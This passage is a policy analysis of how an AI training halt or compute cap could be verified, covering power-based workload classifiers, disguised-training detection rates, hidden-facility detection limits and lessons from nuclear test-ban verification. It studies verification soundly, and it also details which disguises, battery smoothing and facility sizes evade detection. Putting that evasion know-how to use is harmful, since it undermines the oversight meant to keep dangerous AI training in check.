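At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The coalition would develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the chips, so that inspectors could visit less often and allow more kinds of work. Scher and colleagues don't think remote monitoring can replace finding the chips. An owner whose chips are in an unknown place could refuse to install the monitoring software.

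According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, the treaty requires owners to power off chips whose use inspectors can't verify, and inspectors continuously check that those chips stay off. The treaty therefore combines two versions of a halt by allowing small training runs on chips whose use inspectors can verify and requiring all other chips to be off.

Koopmanschap and Barten add shutting down a whole facility as a last resort. Because the chips are gathered in one place, the authority can cut their power from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work even if every subtler method fails. They hope better verification will make it unnecessary, because governments are more likely to join an agreement that lets permitted work continue.

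### Recognising training from outside

Workload classification means working out what chips are doing from signals such as their power use, without seeing the program or the data. It is possible because training and inference use chips differently. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, because it includes a backward pass. When the software adjusts the model's parameters after a batch, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power use briefly drops. In a large run, the chips also alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the whole facility's power use rise and fall.

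Researchers usually record many examples of training, inference and other work, fit a classifier to some of them, and test it on the rest. The classifier is often a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Three studies from 2026 placed the sensor at different distances from the chip.

| Where the signal comes from | Evidence | Result without special disguises | Result against the hardest disguise |
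|---|---|---|---|
| Counters inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Probe on one chip's power supply | 1,610 recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Power meter for a whole facility | Simulated power readings | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

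The percentages aren't directly comparable, because accuracy is the share of all workloads that the method classifies correctly, while a detection rate is the share of training workloads that it catches. The 98.2% also seems to include some disguised runs.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as temperature, memory use and power. Its data came from 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised, along with 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, including scientific calculations and cryptocurrency mining. The paper presents its 98.2% result as applying to undisguised work, but the number of runs behind that result is close to the total for the whole collection, including the disguised runs. The classifier was therefore probably trained on other examples of most of the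 disguises it was tested on.

The classifier's results on unfamiliar disguises are a better guide to how it would perform in a real inspection. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then refitted the classifier. They tested each of 20 families of disguise on a classifier fitted without that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. Detection rates for those disguises fell to 43–87%. Inspectors therefore have a reason to keep the details of their classifier secret, although a treaty partner might want to examine it before accepting its results.

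The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once. This is encouraging because any run near a legal threshold needs many chips, but the largest tests used only eight.

False alarms would be a problem when monitoring many chips. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. If all 3,350 of the developer's chips were doing lawful inference, the classifier would flag about 100 of them at any given time. An inspector can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training.

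A developer who controls the software could also falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on hardware that protects the counters and signs their reports. Chips would need this hardware before inspectors could rely on the method without trusting the data centre's owner.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an H200 so that they didn't have to trust the chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models that weren't in its training data. They also made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. A classifier fitted to three of the disguises almost always detected the fourth, unless the fourth was the hardest one, which it detected 48–88%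 of the time. Adding a test for the brief drop in power when the software updates the parameters raised this to at least 98%.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. A run that normally takes ten weeks would therefore take between 14 and 33 weeks. The delay would give inspectors more time to find the run, and a developer who wanted to finish on schedule would need more chips.

Gargiulo and Kulp arranged the recordings so that each training example included at least one full parameter update. A large run might go longer than five seconds between updates, so an inspector might need longer recordings. They also tested only one chip. Placing a probe on each of the developer's 3,350 chips would take much more work than installing one meter where electricity enters the building.

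Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter would be enough. They looked for the regular rise and fall in power as chips calculate and exchange results together. This rhythm drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so they adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that follows a signal as its frequency changes. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

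An inspector who judged each five-minute period separately, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, would get about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the evidence from a full day, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The strongest disguise they tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but the combined test caught 44% of such runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would catch few of the rest, because nearly all of them looked too much like lawful work for this test ever to detect.

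This disguise didn't slow the chips down, but in experiments with a small language model, training took 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that also holds for large models, a developer would need 1.93 × 10^25 FLOP to match an undisguised run of 10^25 FLOP. But large models may behave differently, and a developer with enough batteries could smooth out the power use without wasting any compute. An inspector could respond by putting a meter between the batteries and the chips.

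The study's main weakness is that all its power readings were simulated. Published measurements support its model of training, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the model of inference themselves and had no real readings to check it against. The method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself. Some lawful work, such as running a model on a large batch of documents, could produce a similar rhythm.

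### Checking for anything undeclared

Under an inference-only halt, an inspector could record what permitted work looks like and treat anything else as suspicious. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200, using a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's. He fitted a detector only to recordings of inference and idle time, and it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training, including training disguised in five ways.

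Kimpson also ran the detector continuously for a day. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, and typically raised the alarm after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at one every 8.8 hours, the developer's 3,350 chips would produce about 380 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could look for alarms on many connected chips at once, since a large training run would affect hundreds of them. This would work well if the false alarms on different chips were unrelated, which a test on one chip can't establish.

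The method depends on recordings that cover all permitted work and contain no training. If inspectors omit one kind of permitted work, the detector usually raises constant alarms, and they will notice the mistake. But if the recordings include training, the detector may treat it as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test for this by running a known training program, but in one of Kimpson's experiments the detector recognised ordinary training and still missed a disguised form. The safest time to make the recordings is therefore when inspectors have full control of the chips. They would also need new recordings whenever the operator introduced a different kind of work, which could happen often at a commercial data centre.

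### Detecting training without measuring its size

All these methods can show that training is taking place, but none measures how many FLOP it uses. Detecting training is enough for an inference-only halt, where any training is a breach. Under a treaty that permits small runs, detection identifies which chips to investigate.

Sensors on individual chips can also give an upper limit on the size of a run. If they show training on 100 H100s for a week, the chips performed at most 6 × 10^22 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. That is far below Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24, though it may be above the level that requires approval. A facility meter doesn't give this limit, because the inspector can't tell which chips are training. The inspector also can't tell whether the rhythm on the meter comes from a small run the facility has permission for or from a larger, hidden one.

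Measuring the total energy doesn't solve the problem. The power that a chip draws is

P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used for everything else. An inspector with a meter knows only P. In their experiments on an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that r varied about 25-fold, mostly because of the number format. Even among 16-bit operations it varied by a factor of two, depending on the values the chip was multiplying. The same meter reading can therefore come from very different amounts of compute.

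One calculation gives the most hidden work that an inspector with a perfect meter could fail to rule out, assuming the declared work really took place. This limit depends on how much energy use the declared work doesn't explain and how much chip time it leaves free. A fully occupied chip has no room for hidden work, and the limit is highest for a chip that spends about 42% of its capacity on declared work.

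The table applies their results to the developer's 3,350 H100s. At full speed, these chips could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in ten weeks. The ratios come from A100s, so the totals are only illustrative.

| Case | Hidden work as a share of full capacity | Hidden operations in ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit with a power meter alone | 1.16 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Amount that a constructed test case could hide | At least 0.41 | At least 8.2 × 10^24 |
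| Upper limit with the tightest extra checks | 0.059 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

The first share is above 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The extra checks include rerunning the declared work under the conditions that inspectors observed. Even with these checks, the amount of hidden work that inspectors can't rule out is slightly above Scher and colleagues' cap. To determine the size of a run, an inspector would therefore still need the developer's logs, a rerun of part of the training or a reliable count of operations from the chips.

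### Finding hidden facilities

None of this monitoring works on chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an agreement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored facilities, keeping new chips from going elsewhere, and finding chips that are already hidden. They conclude that if the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model fell, the first two tasks would remain manageable, but finding hidden facilities would eventually become impossible.

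New chips are relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and three companies make the high-speed memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored facility. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a small number of sites.

Finding existing chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house about 15% of them, or 3 million. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but that doesn't show where the chips are. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too,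 leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Governments might find more than the 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources. Governments could search shipping records, use their intelligence agencies and require owners to report their chips. But a government that wanted to hide chips could leave them out of its reports, so its rivals would still have to look for them.

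Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Smaller facilities use equipment that looks much like ordinary air conditioning. The table also shows how long each facility would take to reach two thresholds at 40% utilisation.

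| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 8 years |

A facility one-tenth the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find could exceed Scher and colleagues' cap in a month. Their registration rule applies even to clusters more than 600 times smaller than the satellite limit, so inspectors would need other ways to find most of the sites it covers.

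As Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis. Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four examples are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may have better images and methods. On the other hand, nobody was trying to hide these facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden deliberately, although this would be difficult at the upper end of that range.

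Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, but factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also draw 10 megawatts continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At 0.1 megawatts, inspectors would also have to distinguish data centres from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Informants and sales records may help, but a small site has fewer employees and leaves fewer records.

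If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 to train in the same time two years from now. The site would shrink from one that satellites can usually find to one that looks like an ordinary commercial building.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold doesn't weaken the monitoring of known chips because inspectors check each one individually. This is convincing if the halt requires the chips to be off, and fairly convincing if it allows only inference, since inspectors then look for any training at all. It is less convincing if the halt allows small training runs. The lower the limit, the less unexplained compute it takes to hide a breach, even at a facility full of inspectors. Shutting the facility down would still work, but it would also end the uses that this kind of halt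 is meant to preserve.

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can't ignore existing chips, even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. If tracking of new chips works, the number of unmonitored chips can't grow after the agreement begins, and inspectors can keep searching for those that remain. But any chips they miss would become more useful for training as methods improved.

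## Does a threshold need more precise measurement than a halt?

Hidden chips are as much of a problem for a cap as for a halt. The two kinds of rule differ in what inspectors have to learn about the chips they can see, and there a halt looks much easier to check. The argument for this has five steps:

1. Under a cap, the size of a training run determines whether it is legal.
2. Developers who would otherwise go further train up to just below the cap.
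3. Near the cap, measurement errors let some illegal runs pass and lead to accusations against some legal ones.
4. Under a halt, a run is illegal because it is training at all, and coarse signals such as power use reveal what kind of work chips are doing.
5. A cap therefore needs precise measurement, and a halt doesn't.

The first step is just the definition of a cap. The second is a prediction, since no AI cap has ever been in force, but experience with nuclear tests gives it some support. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, assumed that a country would test right up to its treaty's limit. A developer under a cap has a similar reason to use all the compute it is allowed.

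Whether the third step holds depends on how large the errors are compared with the gap between what developers lawfully do and what the treaty forbids.

### Slack

Slack is the ratio between the level that a rule forbids and the highest level that it routinely permits. If a treaty forbids runs of F operations and lawful developers go up to P, the slack is F/P. Suppose inspectors' measurements have an error factor of k, so that each reading lies between the true total divided by k and the true total multiplied by k. (Real errors have no hard limit, but k can stand for the range that contains 95% of them.)

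Inspectors who don't want to miss any run of F or more have to act on every reading above F/k. That action level is higher than P as long as

k < F/P

So if the error factor is smaller than the slack, inspectors can catch every forbidden run without acting against a lawful developer whose run they measure correctly. If the error factor is larger, they can catch every forbidden run only by also acting on readings within the legal limit.

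Some false alarms remain even when the error factor is smaller than the slack, because a lawful run of P operations can read as high as kP. They disappear only if kP is below F/k, which means

k² < F/P

With a slack of 10, inspectors can tolerate an error factor of up to 10, and they make no mistakes of either kind if the error factor is below about 3.2.

| Rule | Highest lawful run | Slack | Error factor needed to catch every forbidden run | Error factor needed to avoid false alarms too |
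|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 10^26, with runs close to it | 9 × 10^25 | 1.11 | Below 1.11 | Below 1.05 |
| Cap at 10^26, with chip limits that stop runs at 10^25 | 10^25 | 10 | Below 10 | Below 3.2 |
| Halt that allows only inference | None | Unlimited | Any | Any |

In the first case, a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 26,000 H100s 100 days at 40% utilisation. If the developer runs the same chips in the same building for 11 more days, it breaks the treaty. The two ordinary ways of estimating compute typically differ by a factor of 1.4, which is too much to tell the two runs apart, so inspectors would need the developer's own logs.

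In the second case, inspectors' estimates could be off by a factor of three without causing them to misclassify a training run. A guard band also creates slack by restricting lawful developers. With a tenfold gap, they give up nine tenths of the compute that the cap would allow. An inference-only halt has unlimited slack because developers give up all training. Crude measurement is therefore possible under either kind of rule if developers give up enough otherwise lawful training.

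A threshold used as a filter can leave room for measurement error while restricting developers less than a halt would. Missing a model slightly above the threshold does little harm, so the level above which inspectors must not miss a model may be well above the legal one, and developers can go on training models between the two levels.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets an approval level of 10^22 FLOP and a cap of 10^24, a factor of 100 apart. Inspectors who find an unapproved run can misjudge its size by a factor of 50 and still tell an ordinary user's project from a run above the cap. Developers who want to use more than 10^22 FLOP must accept monitoring, which gives inspectors better evidence. Precise measurement is therefore needed mainly for developers who have already agreed to be inspected. But an approved run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP is still only a factor of 1.11 below the cap.

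There may also be a margin between the cap and the amount of compute that is dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts, isn't enough to train a superintelligence. This kind of margin shrinks over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold margin is gone in about 25 months. The institute imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after it published the draft, and at that rate the margin would already be three to nine times smaller by then.

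### Counting chips instead of operations

A limit on the speed of a cluster creates slack without anyone measuring a training run. An inspector counts the chips and multiplies by the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation, recomputation and the rules for synthetic data don't matter, because the result is the cluster's maximum speed. Developers would presumably build clusters just below the limit, as predicted in step 2, but inspectors can count chips far more exactly than they can estimate a training run's FLOP.

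According to Koopmanschap and Barten, two proposals, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre, would each require a licence for clusters at a hundredth of the speed they would forbid. The table shows how much slack these limits leave if a cluster at the limit runs at full speed for a year. It also includes the registration limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty.

| Limit | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year at full speed | Cap | Slack |
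|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, registration | 16 | 5 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 2 |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 100 | 3.2 × 10^24 | 10^27 | 320 |
| Miotti and colleagues, ban | 10,000 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 10^27 | 3.2 |
| Aguirre, licence | 1,000 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 10^27 | 32 |
| Aguirre, ban | 100,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 10^27 | 0.3 |

An unlicensed cluster under either plan is far too slow to reach the cap in a year. The largest licensed cluster under Miotti's plan would reach about a third of the cap in that time, and it would be about the size of the smallest facility that satellites reliably find. The largest licensed cluster under Aguirre's plan could exceed the cap, so inspectors would also have to measure its training runs.

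Runs longer than a year would have less slack. The law also has to specify a number format, because a cluster that met a 16-bit limit but trained in 8-bit would have about half the slack shown in the table.

The more serious problem is that several clusters can train one model together. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising here. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the much larger corrections that chips exchange in ordinary training. They think engineers could probably build this with small changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a restriction.

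At full speed, 128 H100s perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is 1/25 of a cap of 10^26 FLOP but four times Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24. Isolating groups of this size would therefore keep each one well under the higher cap, but the lower cap would require much smaller groups. Training methods that exchange less data also weaken the restriction, so the permitted connection between groups would have to be slow enough to stop those methods too.

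Unlike FLOP caps, speed limits apply to a cluster whatever it is doing, so a company that only runs existing models may have to divide its chips into smaller groups or get a licence.

### How far coarse signals go under a halt

Step 4 is most convincing for a halt that switches the chips off, because an electricity meter is enough to check it. There is less agreement about halts that allow inference. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying work by signals such as power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors. They thought it might become feasible if inspectors could see the code briefly, which would give them correctly labelled examples from the same machines. The 2026 experiments went better than this judgement suggests, but the best disguises still escaped some of the detectors, and nobody has tested the methods on a large working data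 centre.

Under an inference-only halt, inspectors also need to know how much training could go unnoticed among the lawful work. In the earlier example, inspectors using a power meter and the tightest extra checks couldn't rule out 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden work on 3,350 H100s over ten weeks. If a run becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, that is about one-eightieth of the dangerous amount. With 100,000 chips, the same share of capacity is about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or just over a third of the dangerous amount. If a run is dangerous at 10^24 FLOP, the checks aren't precise enough in either case.

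A halt that permits small training runs, as Scher and colleagues' treaty does, has the measurement problem of a cap as well.

Baker and colleagues give a reason to doubt the conclusion. They argue that much of the verification problem is the same for any rule about AI models, because inspectors have to find out which models, data and code the chips actually used. If inspectors can rerun parts of the declared work and account for the rest of the chips' time, they learn both the type and the size of the work. With such a system, enforcing a cap would take little more effort than enforcing an inference-only halt. But the system doesn't exist yet, and its designers planned for thousands of chips, so a limit on small runs might need a different method.

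Compute accounting also makes a cap easier to enforce than step 5 assumes, because it gives inspectors an upper bound on hidden training. If that bound is well below the cap, inspectors can accept a large error in the estimate. They would need a more precise figure only for declared runs close to the cap.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar rule for years. In July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and 150 kilotons is roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

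The negotiators settled on 150 kilotons because the US Secretary of Defense insisted on at least that much, not because it was easy to verify. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and that President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow before his government raised the figure overnight. Seismic stations outside the testing country could monitor all three levels, and the highest interfered least with the American weapons programme.

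*Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides monitoring into detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion, and estimating its yield. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy, but estimating the yield caused years of argument.

To estimate a yield, seismologists measured the size of the first waves to arrive at many stations and averaged the results into a magnitude m. They then used the relationship

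m = A + B × log q + bias correction

where q is the yield in kilotons. They had worked out the constants A and B from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The bias correction was necessary because the hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well. Without a correction, a Soviet test looked larger than it was. American scientists had known about this effect since the 1960s. When they tested an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

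The US government put the uncertainty of its method at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates would fall between half the true yield and twice the true yield. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that seismologists could do better. Combining independent types of seismic wave reduces the random error according to

K_combined = K^(1/√Z)

where K is the error factor of each method and Z is the number of methods. Three methods with a factor of two each give a combined factor of about 1.5. Test explosions of known yield at the Soviet site would remove most of the remaining bias, and the agency expected the uncertainty to fall to about the level achieved in Nevada, a factor of 1.3.

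Even an uncertainty factor of 1.3 was too large to settle cases at the 150-kiloton limit, because the treaty allowed no margin above it. About half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have estimated yields above the limit. With an uncertainty factor of two, 20 such tests would have a 92% chance of producing at least one estimate of 225 kilotons or more. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit.

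Because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments had agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of the treaty's limit a year wouldn't count as violations. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the measurement problem to enforcing a speed limit. Police don't fine a driver whose speed reads 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone, but they do above 65. By that standard, a reading of 160 kilotons didn't prove a violation, but one of 180 to 190 made a violation likely. The AI Office might use a similar guard band above its threshold before imposing a fine.

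Such a tolerance didn't give the Soviet Union a reliable way to cheat, because random errors raise a reading as often as they lower it. With a factor-of-two uncertainty, a 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. The chance that two such tests would both read that low was about one in 1,600, and for three it was about one in 64,000.

### The charges of cheating

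The treaty did produce false accusations, as step 3 predicts, but mainly because of bias in the estimates rather than random error. When both countries began to observe the limit in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre started reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the centre's own scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. The panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

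From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to allow for differences between the test sites. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that statistical studies of the Soviet tests found a pattern consistent with compliance. In its February 1990 report, the government dropped the claim of likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

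Reducing the random error wouldn't have corrected this mistake. An inspector of AI training could make a similar mistake by counting recomputation, and repeated measurements would only make the inspector more confident in the inflated totals. The remedy in both cases is to calibrate against something known, which for AI training could be a run that the inspectors have counted themselves.

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. Reagan's government claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3.

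In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use CORRTEX. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, it gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American explosion that the US government said was below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons. These readings differ by at most 16%, so they are consistent with the accuracy the US government claimed. But even with a cable beside the bomb, CORRTEX couldn't show whether the test was above or below the limit.

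Politics affected how much precision the United States asked for. In the 1970s its government had accepted a factor of two as adequate. By the late 1980s the standard had become a factor of 1.3, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that many people thought this was only because CORRTEX could supposedly reach it. Van der Vink and Paine accuse officials of exaggerating the uncertainty to delay a complete ban on testing. Paine wasn't a neutral observer, because he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But they quote a former Pentagon official who said that some in the government welcomed CORRTEX's limitations because they would help delay a ban. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990, after the two countries had negotiated new verification rules.

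### A complete ban on testing

Under a complete ban, any nuclear explosion is a violation, so nobody has to decide whether one was 140 or 160 kilotons. Inspectors have to detect very small explosions and distinguish them from other events. CORRTEX can't help with this because it needs a cable in the ground before the explosion.

Detection was already good in the 1980s. Instruments in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away. Identifying the source of a signal was harder. Seismologists could dismiss more than 90% of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes because they were too deep or in an implausible place for an explosion. For the rest, they compared the types of wave, since an explosion pushes outward in all directions while an earthquake comes from blocks of rock sliding past each other. Mining blasts produce waves much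 like those of a nuclear test, and a country could muffle a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

The Office of Technology Assessment's conclusions depended heavily on the size of the explosion.

| Yield | What monitoring could do in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Detect and identify tests with high confidence; no believable way to hide one |
| 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Needed stations inside the country and rules for large chemical explosions; most experts thought about 5 kilotons achievable |
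| Below 1–2 kilotons | No convincing evidence that seismologists could identify muffled tests |

The ban thus replaced a dispute about measurement with one about detection. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* held that a verifiable complete ban was a contradiction. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that some tests would always be too small to monitor with confidence, but argued that a ban could still be worth having if those tests mattered less than the benefits. Inspectors have slack if the smallest test that matters is much larger than the largest one they might miss, so they don't need to find every explosion. The same comparison applies to hidden training under an inference-only halt.

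Better instruments can increase this slack. Van der Vink and Paine reported that by 1993 a joint programme had eleven seismic stations running inside the former Soviet Union. The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested that the two countries could first ban tests above 10 kilotons while building a network meant to monitor tests of 1–2 kilotons, then lower the limit once they knew from experience what the network could do. An AI treaty could likewise start with a higher cap than its monitoring was designed for and lower it later. That would be slow, however, if the compute needed for a dangerous model was falling threefold each year.

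### Where the comparison with AI fails

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth that foreign scientists can record without anyone's permission. Training an AI model uses electricity and gives off heat, but these reveal little from a distance unless the facility is large, and even then they don't show what the chips are doing. An AI treaty therefore depends much more on inspectors getting inside facilities than a treaty on underground explosions does.

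Once inside, inspectors have some advantages over seismologists. A bomb releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second, and nobody can repeat the explosion to check the result. A large training run lasts for weeks or months and leaves logs and saved copies of the model, so inspectors can rerun parts of it. They can also measure the run while it is under way and stop it before it reaches the cap. However, the legal total for a training run depends on which operations the rules include, whereas a bomb's yield is a physical quantity that doesn't depend on the treaty.

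The low odds of getting away with repeated cheating are also less reassuring for AI. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty partly because they thought the Soviet Union would gain little military advantage from a single test that escaped accurate measurement, and that a series of such tests would be detected. An AI developer might need only one successful run above the cap, because it could then copy the model as often as it liked. Inspectors would have only one measurement, rather than a series from which to estimate a pattern.

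The Office of Technology Assessment also expected a factor of two to matter less at lower limits, since at 1 kiloton it means a range of only 0.5 to 2 kilotons. That reasoning doesn't apply to training compute, because the benefit of extra compute depends roughly on the proportional increase. A developer that doubles its compute gains about as much at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^26.

A halt differs most from a nuclear test ban in how much lawful activity could hide a violation. Industrial explosions of 1 to 10 kilotons happened less than once a year, so seismologists had few innocent events of that size to rule out. Inference, however, runs all day on the same chips as training in most of the facilities an inspector would visit. A halt that allows inference is harder to monitor in this respect than a test ban, and only switching off the chips avoids the difficulty.
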